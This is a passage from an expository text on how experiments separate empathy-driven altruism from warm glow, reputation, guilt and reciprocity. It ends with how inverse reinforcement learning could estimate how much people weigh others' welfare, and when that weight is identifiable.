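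Batson replied that these events had also distracted people. Someone who has just received a gift, or is thinking about a drug, may stop thinking about the victim and feel less concern. Batson and colleagues (1989) therefore told some participants that a mood-lifting experience was coming whether or not they helped. Anyone helping only to cheer themselves up could now wait for that instead. Participants high in empathy still helped in both studies, one with electric shocks and one with the orphaned student and her siblings.

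Schaller and Cialdini (1988) ran a similar experiment and claimed support for negative-state relief, but conceded that the evidence was weak. The amount of help people offered favoured their account, but the result was statistically reliable only after they adjusted for the time of semester. The proportion of people who helped at all fitted Batson's hypothesis at least as well. Batson and Shaw conclude that the sadness account is "probably wrong", though they add that they may be wrong themselves. They are parties to the dispute, but Cialdini, Brown and colleagues also wrote, in *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship* (1997), that Batson's position did "appear to have won the war in important respects", and their new challenge did not rest on sadness.

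### When the other person is partly oneself

In 1997, Cialdini and colleagues challenged the distinction between self and other. They argued that taking someone's perspective, or being close to them, leads people to see more of themselves in that person, which they called oneness. If a woman sees part of herself in her brother, helping him is partly helping herself, and the words "selfish" and "selfless" no longer clearly apply.

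In their first study, 90 students each thought of a near stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a family member, and imagined that this person had just lost their apartment. The students chose how much help to offer, from no help to a rent-free room, with options such as an apartment guide in between. The researchers scored each option by how much it would demand of the helper, up to 8.3. The students also rated their concern, distress and sadness from 1 to 7. To measure oneness, the researchers asked them to pick one of seven pairs of increasingly overlapping circles to represent the relationship, and to say how much they would use the word "we" to describe it.

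| Average score | Near stranger | Acquaintance | Good friend | Family member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help offered | 1.20 | 4.13 | 6.63 | 6.89 |
| Empathic concern | 3.04 | 4.36 | 4.21 | 4.50 |
| Oneness | 1.52 | 3.16 | 4.52 | 4.57 |

Good friends received much more help than acquaintances, but no more concern. Oneness rose along with help. Cialdini and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that estimates how much help changes with one rating while the others stay fixed. Each extra point of empathic concern was associated with 0.90 more points of help. This fell to 0.62 with distress and sadness held fixed, and to 0.11, too small to distinguish from zero, with oneness held fixed as well. Oneness accounted for 30 percent of the differences in helping that no other rating explained, and concern for less than half a percent. Two more studies, with 74 and 263 students, showed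 the same pattern for needs ranging from a phone call to a home for orphaned children.

The students only imagined the evictions and never had to give up a room. Cialdini and colleagues compare them to people watching a film, who feel real emotions, but the doubt is whether the students would really have helped. The measure of oneness is a bigger problem because it is a rating of the relationship, which the researchers had varied. Students who chose overlapping circles may simply have been reporting that the person was a brother, and people take in their brothers out of love, duty, habit and family pressure. If so, oneness predicts help well because it combines all the reasons people have for helping those close to them.

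It is also not obvious that oneness makes help self-interested. Cialdini and colleagues say that people who feel it do not confuse their bodies or circumstances with the other person's. If a woman knows that her brother has no bed and wants him to have one for its own sake, her ultimate goal is his welfare. Cialdini and colleagues also appeal to evolution, since relatives share some of their genes and cues such as kinship and familiarity signal this. That might explain where her desire came from, but the origin of a desire can differ from its object, as Piccinini and Schulz noted of desires learned through reward.

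Batson had already granted that his hypothesis needs a distinct self and other. He doubted that people ever truly merge, and suggested that caring about someone may sharpen the distinction. In a direct reply, Batson, Sager and colleagues (1997) varied both empathy and whether the person in need belonged to the participants' own group. They reported that empathy increased helping, with no sign that merging was responsible. In *Does Empathy Lead to Anything More Than Superficial Helping* (1997), Cialdini's group answered that Batson's team had not measured the rival motives properly. They argued that self-other overlap explains costly help and that empathy alone leads at best to superficial help. Batson and others later found that students felt more concern for an injured child or puppy than for an injured fellow student, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that concern depends on seeing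 oneself in the victim.

### What larger samples changed

Many of these experiments had between ten and twenty people in each group. *Digital Altruists* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger online test, with the analysis fixed in advance. Participants encountered a distressed person and could write a supportive message. Empathic concern predicted how supportive the messages were, while distress, sadness and self-other overlap did not explain the help. This favours Batson over Cialdini, at least for help as small as a supportive message to a stranger. The study bears on the sources of empathy and on self-other overlap, but not on the contrast between easy and hard escape.

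Contrary to the usual account of these experiments, the study also found that instructions to imagine the person's feelings did not clearly raise concern above the level of participants who got no instructions, whereas instructions to stay objective lowered it. McAuliffe, Carter and colleagues (2020) reviewed many earlier experiments and came to the same conclusion. In studies like Toi and Batson's, the "high empathy" group may therefore have felt a roughly normal level of concern, while the "low empathy" group had been told to stay objective. This suggests that concern is more common in daily life than the labels imply. It also means that a model trained on data from such experiments would learn to distinguish ordinary from suppressed feeling.

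### Why testing one benefit at a time is not enough

Cialdini and colleagues make a criticism of Batson's programme that holds even if the doubts about oneness are justified. Batson ruled out distress, disapproval, guilt and sadness as explanations for helping, but each in a different set of situations. People in the experiment on sadness, for example, might have helped to escape guilt.

Two purely self-interested people could produce Batson's pattern in both experiments. Suppose people help only to relieve their own distress and avoid guilt, and the burden of helping is 3. Each benefit is worth 2 to a person low in empathy and 4 to a person high in empathy. If both benefits require helping, both people help, since their totals of 4 and 8 are more than 3. If escape is easy, both can relieve their distress without helping, so avoiding guilt is the only remaining reason to help. That is worth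 2 to the person low in empathy, who leaves, and 4 to the person high in empathy, who stays. An excuse has the same effect, except that it removes the guilt and leaves the distress.

Removing both benefits at once would show whether people help for the sake of either one. Cialdini and colleagues tried something similar with statistics, measuring several feelings together and controlling for them. But a rating of how sad someone feels does not show whether she helps *in order to* stop feeling sad, so changing the situation remains the better test.

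The experiments have made several simple self-interested explanations of helping hard to believe. The wish to escape the distress of watching someone suffer does not explain why people high in empathy help, and neither does fear of what others will think. The evidence is good against avoiding guilt and seeking praise as explanations, and decent against relieving sadness. Someone who believes all helping is self-interested can still argue that people help for a mixture of benefits, each of which is enough when another is missing. That is possible, but nobody would have predicted it in advance, and anyone who argues it has to say which benefits were at work in each experiment. On balance, the evidence favours Batson's view but does not prove it.

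### The column that most records lack

In the Elaine experiment, helping was a better sign of high empathy when escape was easy. The high-empathy group accounted for ten of the twelve women who helped when escape was easy, and nine of the sixteen who helped when it was hard. Labelling every helper "high empathy" would therefore be right 83 percent of the time with an easy escape but 56 percent with a hard one, which is barely better than chance. Without a record of how easily each woman could leave, helping is much weaker evidence of empathy.

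Even the full record is not enough to determine any one woman's motive. Two of the eleven low-empathy women also helped when they were free to leave, so perhaps two of the ten high-empathy women who helped would have done so without the extra empathy. The experiment measures a difference between groups, and each woman chose only once.

A charity's log typically contains a name, an amount and a date. It does not record whether the donor could have closed the page and forgotten about it, or whether she will soon meet the recipient. Adding that information would help less than it did in the laboratory, because Batson randomly assigned who could leave, whereas people elsewhere partly choose their own situations. For example, a man who visits his sick neighbour every day finds it hard to stop, and he may be in that position partly because he cared about the neighbour in the first place.

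## Which choices about money make the motives come apart?

The altruist, the warm-glow giver and the reputation seeker each gave 2 of their 10 dollars to a stranger with nothing while the neighbours watched. Two changes to that situation are enough to tell the three givers apart.

Suppose that, before the donor decides, the government taxes her 2 dollars and passes them to the stranger. She now has 8 dollars and he has 2. The altruist maximises ln(8 − g) + 0.25 ln(2 + g), and she stops where the two slopes are equal:

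1/(8 − g) = 0.25/(2 + g), so 2 + g = 0.25 × (8 − g), so g = 0

The stranger already has the 2 dollars she wanted him to have, and she doesn't mind how he got them, so she gives nothing. Paying a tax brings the other two neither a glow nor the neighbours' admiration, so they maximise ln(8 − g) + 0.25 ln(g). The maximum is at g = 0.25 × (8 − g), so each gives 1.6 dollars.

In the original case, without the tax, the altruist and the warm-glow giver still give 2 dollars if the neighbours leave, but the reputation seeker gives nothing.

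| Donor | Original case, watched | After the tax, watched | Original case, unwatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Warm-glow giver | 2 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Reputation seeker | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |

After 10,000 watched gifts, the researcher's probabilities for the altruist and the other two types were still 50, 30 and 20 percent. If the same donor gives 1.60 dollars after the tax, that rules out the altruist and changes the probabilities to 0, 60 and 40 percent. If she then gives 2 dollars in private, that rules out the reputation seeker and leaves only the warm-glow giver. Real donors make mistakes and have mixed motives, so a researcher would need to observe more than two choices in these situations.

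### Gifts that cannot help the recipient

Economists call it crowding out when one party's contribution reduces another's. In the table, the tax lowers the altruist's gift by the full 2 dollars and the other gifts by only 40 cents. Andreoni built his 1990 theory on this contrast. If donors cared only about how much a charity has to spend, and the government taxed them to fund a grant to it, they would cut their gifts by the amount of the tax and the charity would gain nothing. If they also value the act of giving, they cut their gifts by less than the tax, so crowding out is incomplete.

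In *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, Crumpler and Grossman tested whether students would give to a charity when their gifts could not increase the amount it received. Each student got 10 dollars, or 15 in the last session, and picked a charity from a list of ten. The experimenters reduced their own contribution by a dollar for every dollar the student gave, so the charity always received the same fixed sum. A student who wanted only to help the charity had no reason to give. Yet of the 102 students who showed they understood the rules, 57 percent gave something, and the average gift was about 20 percent of the money. In comparable experiments where gifts did add to the charity's income, people gave between 30 and 49 percent.

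Even when the charity's total is fixed, a gift saves the experimenters money. A student who felt kindly towards them, or who thought they wanted to see donations, might therefore give without feeling any warm glow. *An Experimental Investigation of Intrinsic Motivations for Giving* describes a design that checks for this by having the same people choose whether to give to the experimenters themselves, to a charity whose total is fixed, and to a charity through an ordinary donation. If they give little directly to the experimenters, kindness towards the experimenters cannot explain much of what they give when the total is fixed.

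Carpenter, Lyford and Zhang (2024), in *A behaviorally validated warm glow questionnaire*, made a similar comparison online with 310 American adults, each of whom had a 2-dollar bonus to divide. They gave 72 cents on average when the gift added to the charity's income and 55 cents, about three quarters as much, when it did not. The share who gave nothing was 28 percent in the first case and 43 percent in the second.

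Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, found nearly the opposite when donors could change the recipient's situation. They paired each of 85 students with a child whose home had just burned. The student could give money to buy the child books, a foundation would add a fixed amount, and nobody else would buy the child any. Each student made the decision six times with different amounts, knowing that the researchers would carry out one of the six at random.

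In one comparison, the foundation's donation rose from 4 to 10 dollars while the student's own money fell from 46 to 40, which has the same effect as a 6-dollar tax. In another, the donation rose from 28 to 34 dollars and the student's money again fell by 6. After adjusting for students who gave everything or nothing, the researchers estimated that each dollar moved reduced gifts by 97 cents in the first comparison and 82 cents in the second. The first estimate is statistically indistinguishable from complete crowding out, so a researcher who ran only that comparison would have concluded that the students were pure altruists, whereas the second alone would have suggested that warm glow also motivated them.

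The same preferences can produce both figures. The first few books matter a great deal to a child who has none, and the next few matter less, but the pleasure of giving them remains. So the more others have given, the more warm glow influences the decision to give another dollar. The evidence that crowding out fell is moderate, since a drop this large would appear about 7 times in 100 if crowding out had not fallen.

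A single crowding-out figure is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a study finds that donors cut their gifts by 80 cents for every dollar of tax. This doesn't show that they are about four-fifths altruistic, because a pure warm-glow giver who always gives away 80 percent of her income would also give 80 cents less after losing a dollar to tax. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues show that infinitely many mixtures of altruism and warm glow produce the same figure, and they recommend measuring crowding-out at several levels of other people's giving.

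Their result may also explain why Carpenter's online donors looked so different. Two dollars make no visible difference to the Red Cross, so an altruist has little reason to send them, and the people who do probably have another motive. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues calculate that their students, with 40 dollars to divide, would give the last dollar of their gift purely for the warm glow once others had given the child about 62 dollars. The same person could act like an altruist towards one child and like a warm-glow giver towards a large charity without any change in what they care about.

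The share of people classed as altruists varies with the method too. Chan, Knowles and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring strength of altruistic motives*, gave 357 people a fixed-total choice like Crumpler and Grossman's, then an unannounced second chance to give, this time with real effect. They classed the 36 percent who gave only the first time as warm-glow givers, the 9 percent who gave only the second time as pure altruists, and the 48 percent who gave both times as a mixture. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues fitted a model to each student's six choices and classed 43.5 percent as pure altruists. The two-step method assumes that people fully satisfy their desire for warm glow in the first step. The evidence for this is a trial in which 18 people faced the fixed-total choice twice and none gave the second time. If the assumption is wrong, some of the 48 percent are warm-glow givers who gave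 again because they wanted a little more warm glow.

The circumstances also have to vary enough to tell the motives apart. Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997) and Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) both ran group games in which the cost of contributing and the benefit to others changed separately. Palfrey and Prisbrey found warm glow and no significant altruism, while Goeree, Holt and Laury found mostly altruism. Crumpler and Grossman suggest the results differed because the cost ranged widely in the first study but took only two values in the second, while the benefit to others varied over a similar range in both. A model trained on records in which the recipient always gains the same amount could not learn whether the donor cares about that amount.

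The result of a tax test also depends on whether donors know about the tax and count it as their own gift. Crumpler and Grossman describe an experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005) in which people had 18 dollars and their charity had 2, or 15 and 5. Some learned only these amounts, while others learned that they had started with 20 dollars and that a tax had sent the rest to the charity. Crowding out was zero when the tax was hidden and complete when the experimenters announced it. An altruist should react the same way in both cases, since the charity has the same money. The researchers concluded that people were giving for the warm glow, and that those who knew about the tax felt they had already given. A warm-glow giver who counts a 2-dollar tax as her own gift maximises ln(8 − g) + 0.25 ln(2 + g), which is the altruist's formula, so she also gives nothing. The middle column of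 the table therefore separates her from the altruist only if she doesn't count the tax as her gift.

Fundraisers can also change the message without changing what a donation does. *Do Appeals to Donor Benefits Raise More Money* reports a field experiment with 540,000 Alaskans in which an appeal to warm glow made people 4.5 percent more likely to give and raised the amount by 20 percent, while an appeal to the benefit for recipients had no effect on average. This suggests that some donors care about how giving makes them feel. It doesn't show that donors are indifferent to recipients, because people who give to a food bank already know that it feeds people and may not need a reminder.

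### Taking away the audience

Reputation is easier to test, in principle, because the experimenter can hide who gave what. The usual setting is the dictator game, in which one person divides money with another who has no say. *Altruism in Experiments* (Andreoni, Harbaugh and Vesterlund, 2007) reports that people in this game give away about 25 percent on average. When Hoffman and colleagues (1994) made sure that even the researchers did not know who had given what, the average fell to about 10 percent.

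More than half of the giving would then depend on somebody knowing about it. But people who cannot be traced may also doubt that the money will arrive, and the average was 25 percent again in a later anonymous experiment by Bohnet and Frey. Crumpler and Grossman addressed the doubt about delivery by having a randomly chosen participant walk to the mailbox with the experimenter and watch the cheques go in. Their experiment also shows how easily an audience effect can be confused with the effect of another change. In the first two sessions, where students could have their names listed as donors, 77 percent gave. In the later sessions 51 percent gave, but the researchers had both dropped the list of names and added a quiz on the rules, so either change could be responsible.

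Money offers a sharper test of whether people act for reputation. Weiß and colleagues describe an experiment by Ariely and colleagues (2009) in which people could support a charity in public or in private, with or without a payment to themselves. The payment increased their support in private but reduced it in public. Someone who cares about the charity or the pleasure of giving has no reason to turn down money just because others can see it, but someone who wants admiration does, because onlookers who know about the payment may think she acted for the money. They may even judge her harshly. Weiß and colleagues cite research in which people thought worse of someone who profited from a charitable act than of someone who profited without doing any good.

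An audience could increase giving for reasons other than reputation, such as by reminding people of the cause. But a reminder would not explain why payment increases giving in private and backfires in public, so Ariely's design is the better evidence for reputation. Neither design can separate altruism from warm glow, because donors with either motive give as much in private as in public. Privacy also doesn't remove people's wish to think well of themselves.

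### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested whether generous people care about the recipient or about feeling that they have behaved decently. In their dictator game, one participant chose between taking 6 dollars and giving the recipient 1, or giving them both 5. Most people choose the even split when they can see the amounts, and many researchers had taken this as a preference for being nice (Marginal Revolution, *Moral Wiggle Room*, 2006).

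In another version, the dictator saw only her own payments. The recipient might get 1 dollar if she chose the 6-dollar option and 5 dollars if she chose the 5-dollar option, as before. Or the recipient's amounts might be swapped, so that the selfish choice was also the kind one. She could find out which by clicking a button, for free.

A person who values the recipient's dollars at half her own (λ = 0.5) should click to see what the recipient would get. If she doesn't look, her best choice is the 6-dollar option, which gives the recipient 3 dollars on average and is worth 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.50 to her. If she looks, half the time she will choose the even split, worth 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.50, and half the time she can take 6 dollars while the recipient gets 5, worth 6 + 0.5 × 5 = 8.50. Looking is therefore worth 8 dollars to her on average, 50 cents more than not looking.

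Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, report that 40 percent of participants in such experiments avoid information they could easily have had, and that altruistic behaviour falls by 15.6 percentage points as a result. These figures come from 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Some of those who avoided the information may have been careless or in a hurry. But Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, controlled for alternative explanations, kept participants anonymous even to the experimenters, and confirmed the original result. Since nobody could link these participants to their choices, they were presumably protecting their opinion of themselves.

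Dana and colleagues also had two dictators decide together, with the uneven split going ahead only if both chose it. Either could still guarantee the recipient 5 dollars by choosing the even split, so an altruist had as good a reason to choose it as when deciding alone. But according to Marginal Revolution, each dictator was much more likely to choose selfishly than when deciding alone. The article's conclusion that true preferences appear only when no one person can take the blame seems too strong. People in the shared version may have felt less responsible for the outcome while still caring somewhat about the recipient, and in the experiments on ignorance 60 percent of participants did look.

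These designs separate concern for the recipient from the wish to see oneself as fair. They don't separate that wish from the wish to avoid guilt, because ignorance serves both. They also show that an altruism weight calculated from informed choices can mislead. A woman who takes the even split whenever she knows the amounts seems to have a λ of at least 0.25, since she gives up 1 dollar so that the recipient gains 4. But if she would rather not know the amounts, that weight doesn't describe what she will do when she has an excuse.

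### Avoiding the request

Some people give because they find it hard to refuse. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* lists asking face to face among the tactics that reliably raise more money. Such a request could work by reminding people of a cause they care about or by making it awkward to say no.

DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, separated altruism from social pressure by letting people avoid the request. Their collectors went door to door near Chicago, and some households first found a flyer on the doorknob that gave the time of the visit. People who wanted to give could then make sure they were home, while those who would give only under pressure could be out. The flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9 to 25 percent. When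 it also had a "do not disturb" box to tick, giving fell by 28 to 42 percent, mostly in gifts under 10 dollars. The researchers estimated that saying no to a collector felt as bad as losing 3.80 dollars when the charity was local and 1.44 dollars when it was from another state.

The large gifts mostly remained, so the people who made them probably wanted to give. Their reason is still unclear, because a warm-glow giver or someone who enjoys a collector's thanks would open the door just as gladly as an altruist.

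This exit also differs from the one in the Elaine experiment, where the women had already seen Elaine suffer when they got the chance to leave. A household that ticks the box never hears about the sick children. If the collector had described them, the person who ticked it might have felt real concern and given because of it. She may even have ticked the box because she knows how easily such stories move her. Avoiding a request is therefore weaker evidence of self-interest than leaving after seeing the need.

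A choice between situations can separate the motives further than the flyer did. Evren and Minardi (2011) define warm-glow givers as people who prefer to have a selfish option available, even when they don't intend to take it. Suppose our donor can choose, before she meets the stranger, between dividing 10 dollars freely and an arrangement in which she keeps 8 and he automatically gets 2. The altruist doesn't mind which, because the stranger ends up with 2 dollars either way. The warm-glow giver wants to divide the money herself, because an automatic payment gives her no glow. Now add a third option, in which she keeps 9.50 dollars and nobody asks her for anything. The altruist refuses it because the stranger would get nothing, and the warm-glow giver refuses it because she would have nothing to feel good about. A donor who gives 2 dollars only because she can't say no takes the 9.50.

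### Repaying a kindness

All of these donors gave to strangers. When two people have dealt with each other before, or expect to again, a gift can also be a repayment or an investment.

Economists study this with the trust game. A sender and a receiver each start with some money. The sender may pass any part of hers to the receiver, and the experimenter multiplies the amount she passes. The receiver may then choose to send some back. Both usually pass money, though a receiver who wanted only money would return nothing, and a sender who expected that would send nothing.

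A sender may be generous or may hope for a profit, and a receiver who gives money back may care about the sender or may be returning a favour. Cox (2004) separated these motives with two comparisons. He compared senders with people who could pass money in the same way to someone unable to return any, and receivers with people whose extra money came from the experimenter's decision rather than a sender's kindness. According to Andreoni and colleagues, Cox attributed to altruism 60 percent of what senders passed and 42 percent of what receivers returned.

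The subtraction assumes that a favour adds a separate motive without changing the receiver's altruism. If the neighbour's drive to the hospital made the woman fond of him, she now gives more because she cares more, but Cox's method would count the extra as reciprocity. His design separates altruism from the response to a past favour or the hope of a future one, but not from warm glow, because people can enjoy giving to someone who has never done anything for them.

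The effect of a favour also seems to fade with time. Andreoni and colleagues describe an experiment by Gneezy and List (2006) in which students took a one-day job in a library. Some learned on arrival that they would earn 67 percent more than agreed. They worked harder than the others for the first 90 minutes, but after lunch there was no difference.

In an ordinary trust game, a receiver may send money back because she dislikes having more than the sender or because she would feel guilty about disappointing him. Both motives lead to the same payment. Van Baar, Chang and Sanfey (2019), in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making*, separated them by hiding the true multiplier from the sender, who believed that the experimenter multiplied his money by 4. The receiver knew the true multiplier, which was 2, 4 or 6, and knew that the sender would never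 find out.

Suppose he sends all 10 of his units and expects half of the resulting 40 back. A receiver who starts with nothing would return these amounts:

| True multiplier | Receiver holds | Returned by someone who dislikes inequality | Returned by someone who avoids guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 60 | 30 | 20 |

Only the middle row describes the ordinary game. With a multiplier of 2, the person who avoids guilt has to return everything to meet his expectations, and with a multiplier of 6 she can meet them and keep 40 without telling him. Some of van Baar and colleagues' participants fitted one column or the other, and some kept most of the money. Others switched between equality and meeting expectations, whichever was cheaper, returning 10 in the top row and 20 in the bottom row. A model given only the middle row's data would classify them as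 fair-minded.

The hidden multiplier does not separate other motives. Someone may dislike inequality because she feels sorry for the person with less, or because she thinks equal shares are right. She may want to meet the sender's expectations for his sake, or to avoid feeling guilty.

None of these experiments isolates empathy as a feeling. They can show that a donor responds to what the recipient ends up with, rather than to the act of giving or to who is watching. A woman moved by the stranger's hunger responds this way, but so does one who feels nothing in particular and believes that nobody should go without food. Andreoni and colleagues say that researchers recognise altruism only by elimination, as the part of generosity that no ulterior motive explains. That remainder may include sympathy, principle, and selfish motives nobody has thought of yet. To find out whether feeling matters,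 an experimenter has to change the feeling, as Batson did by asking people to imagine how someone in need felt.

### What a dataset would have to record

The experiments point to five circumstances that a researcher should write down beside every gift or refusal before asking a model about motives.

| Circumstance | What to record |
|---|---|
| Who was watching | Whether the recipient, other people or the researcher could learn who gave, and whether they knew of any payment to the giver |
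| What the actor knew | What she believed the gift would do, and whether she could have found out more |
| Whether refusal was easy | Whether she could avoid the request, and whether she had heard about the need before she got the chance |
| What others gave | How much the recipient already had or would get anyway, and whether any of it came from the actor's own taxes |
| Past dealings | Favours in either direction, when they happened, and whether the two expect to meet again |

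These columns help only if their entries vary independently of one another. Suppose that in some town every gift made while others watch goes to a neighbour who has done the giver a favour, and every private gift goes to a stranger. A model could predict these gifts very well, but it couldn't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of the favour. Even if each circumstance is only a yes or a no, five of them make 32 combinations, and a charity's records may contain only two or three of those. To draw conclusions about an individual, a researcher also needs several choices from that person. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues used six choices per student, which varied only the student's money and the foundation's donation.

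She should also note whether the money was real. *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026) describes an online experiment with 1,195 people. Those dividing imaginary money clustered around the even split, while those dividing real money made more varied choices, whether the amount was £1 or £5. Collecting data with imaginary money is much cheaper, but people who would choose differently with real money may make the same choices.

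## Can inverse reinforcement learning recover how much people care about others?

The tests with a tax and with absent neighbours work because the researcher wrote down the rival formulas beforehand and knew where their predictions differ. Inverse reinforcement learning is for cases where she has a record of behaviour but no formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function and learns by trial and error which actions collect the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, it receives the actions and searches for a reward function that would explain them. If that function includes a term for other people's welfare, the number multiplying that term is an estimate of λ.

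Engineers and economists worked on this problem before computer scientists did. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces it to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether someone watching an optimal control system could recover the costs it minimises. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives two reasons for wanting a solution: to teach a program a skill from demonstrations, and to find out what reward a natural system is pursuing. The study of motives needs the second, but most later work has served the first, which doesn't require finding the true reward. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) notes that researchers mainly use the inferred reward as a mathematical step towards copying the demonstrator.

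### From choices to rewards

The observer describes a person's world as a set of situations, called states. For each state she lists the available actions and the chance that each one leads to each possible next state. An action earns an immediate reward and also affects what is possible later, so the person weighs its total value, Q, which is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward one step away is worth nine tenths of the same reward now.

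People don't always choose the best action, so researchers commonly assume that an action becomes more likely as its value rises:

chance of action a = exp(β × Q(a)) ÷ the sum of exp(β × Q) over all available actions

Here exp(x) is e raised to the power x, and β measures how closely choices follow values. A person with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost always takes the action she values most. Suppose β is 1. If sharing is worth 1 more to her than keeping, she shares with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73 percent. If it is worth 2 more, she shares about 88 percent of the time. An observer who sees her share 73 times in 100 can reverse the calculation and estimate that sharing is worth ln(73/27), or about 1, more to her than keeping.

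If she never lapsed, the observer would learn that she prefers sharing but not by how much. Even with lapses, the observer learns only β multiplied by the difference in reward. A difference of 2 with β = 0.5 also produces 73 percent, so the inferred rewards have no fixed unit unless the observer already knows β.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell called the main difficulty degeneracy, meaning that many reward functions make the observed behaviour optimal. At the extreme, a function that gives every action the same reward makes every action optimal, so it fits anything a perfect planner might do. They suggested choosing the function that makes the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but it may not be what the person wanted.

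The noisy-choice formula rules out a constant reward function, since a person with no preferences would act at random, but it leaves many other reward functions possible. Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who did not know how competent the person was, the observer here knows exactly how the person turns rewards into choices, but still cannot identify the rewards.

Suppose a woman has cooked a meal for a sick neighbour. At home she can walk to his door or stay in, and at the door she can hand over the meal or leave with it. Two reward functions might describe her, ignoring discounting:

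| Action | She wants him fed | She also enjoys the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to his door | 0 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Hand over the meal | 10 | 6 |
| Leave with the meal | 0 | −4 |

In both columns, handing over the meal at the door is worth 10 points more than leaving with it, and walking there and handing it over is worth 10 points in total. The noisy-choice formula gives each action the same probability in both columns, so we could not tell which column is right however many evenings we watched her.

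Ng, Harada and Russell described the general method, known as potential shaping, in 1999. You can assign any number to each state, then adjust the reward for every action by adding the number of the state it leads to (after discounting) and subtracting the number of the state it starts from. In the table, the door has the number 4 and every other state has 0. The woman gains reward on arriving at the door and loses it again on leaving, so her choices do not change.

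Cao and colleagues calculate how much of a reward function behaviour leaves undetermined. With n states and k actions, a reward function contains n × k numbers. The choice probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they provide only n × (k − 1) independent constraints, and n numbers remain free. In a game with 512 states and five actions, 512 of the 2,560 numbers would remain undetermined even if we knew someone's behaviour completely.

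*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes another ambiguity, which arises when the reward can depend on an action's outcome. Moving reward from one possible outcome to another doesn't change behaviour as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Suppose a gift to a stranger gets lost in the post half the time. One donor values sending it at 10 if it arrives and 0 if it doesn't, because she wants the stranger to have it. Another values sending it at 5 either way, because he wants to have given it. Sending the gift is worth 5 on average to each of them, so they send it equally often despite their different motives.

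Cao and colleagues also prove that a second environment can remove the ambiguity. If a person has the same reward function in two environments that differ enough, an observer can recover it up to a constant, which doesn't affect choices. The environments differ enough when no set of shaping numbers works in both. In the example, suppose the neighbour has moved away and the woman knows that walking to his house won't get him fed. If she only wanted him fed, walking there and staying in are both worth 0, so she goes half the time. If the visit itself was worth 4 to her, she goes 98 percent of the time. For the donors, a more reliable postal service would provide the second environment.

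### Changing the partner

Another person can supply the second environment. Suppose A can share something with B, and she does so 73 percent of the time. With β = 1, she prefers sharing by 1 point. She may simply like sharing, or sharing may cost her 1 point and give B 4 points, which she values at half her own:

| | A likes sharing | A values B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| A's own reward from sharing | +1 | −1 |
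| λ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total with B, who gains 4 | +1 | −1 + 0.5 × 4 = +1 |
| Total with C, who gains nothing | +1 | −1 |
| How often A shares with C | 73% | 27% |

These are only two of infinitely many possibilities, because any λ fits A's behaviour towards B if her own reward from sharing is 1 − 4λ. We can tell them apart by observing A with a new partner, C, who gains a different amount. If A shares with C as readily as with B, she likes sharing itself, and if she mostly stops, she was responding to how much B gained.

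The example assumes that the observer knows what B and C gain. If she has only a record of behaviour, she has to infer their gains from how they act, and they may care about A too. She then has to estimate several reward functions and several values of λ together, because each estimate depends on the others.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study this full problem. They assume that each agent acts on the following sum:

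total reward = own reward + λ × average of the other agents' own rewards

The scale for λ comes from the psychologist Jack Sawyer, who proposed it in 1966. An agent with λ = 0 ignores the others, one with λ = 1 counts the average partner's reward as much as its own, and one with λ = −1 values harming the others as much as benefiting itself. Every agent follows the noisy-choice formula in response to how the others behave, so none could improve its total by changing its own behaviour alone.

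Even an observer who already knows every λ can't determine the agents' own rewards by watching one group, because of potential shaping, just as with a single person. To rule out potential shaping, Villin and Dimitrakakis watch the same agent in two groups. Partners' moves also affect the next state, so the same action can have different results in different groups. For example, sharing a tomato with a cook who puts it in the pot leads to a different state from sharing it with one who ignores it.

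The two groups must meet a mathematical requirement called the rank condition. The partners must behave differently enough that the only shaping that works for both groups is adding the same number to every state. A replacement for B who plays exactly as B did would add no information. Two partners who differ in only a few states may not be enough either, because the observer could still adjust the numbers in all the other states.

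Their main theorem covers n-player games with a pool of n + 1 agents, where the observer sees each agent in two groups. Unlimited observation determines each λ exactly, and each agent's own rewards up to a constant, if and only if the rank condition holds for every agent's pair of groups. In a two-player game with three agents, observing all three possible pairs is enough.

The proof starts from the correct solution and tries to change one λ without changing anybody's behaviour. Suppose the observer raises A's λ from 0.5 to 0.6. She has three ways of hiding the change:

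- She can change the value A places on each state, but the rank condition allows her only to add the same amount everywhere, whereas the effect of a higher λ varies with what the partners are getting.
- She can lower A's own reward to cancel the extra concern, but the amount that works when A plays with B is wrong when A plays with C.
- She can shrink the partners' rewards to five sixths of their size, so that λ times their reward stays the same, but then the partners' own choices no longer fit.

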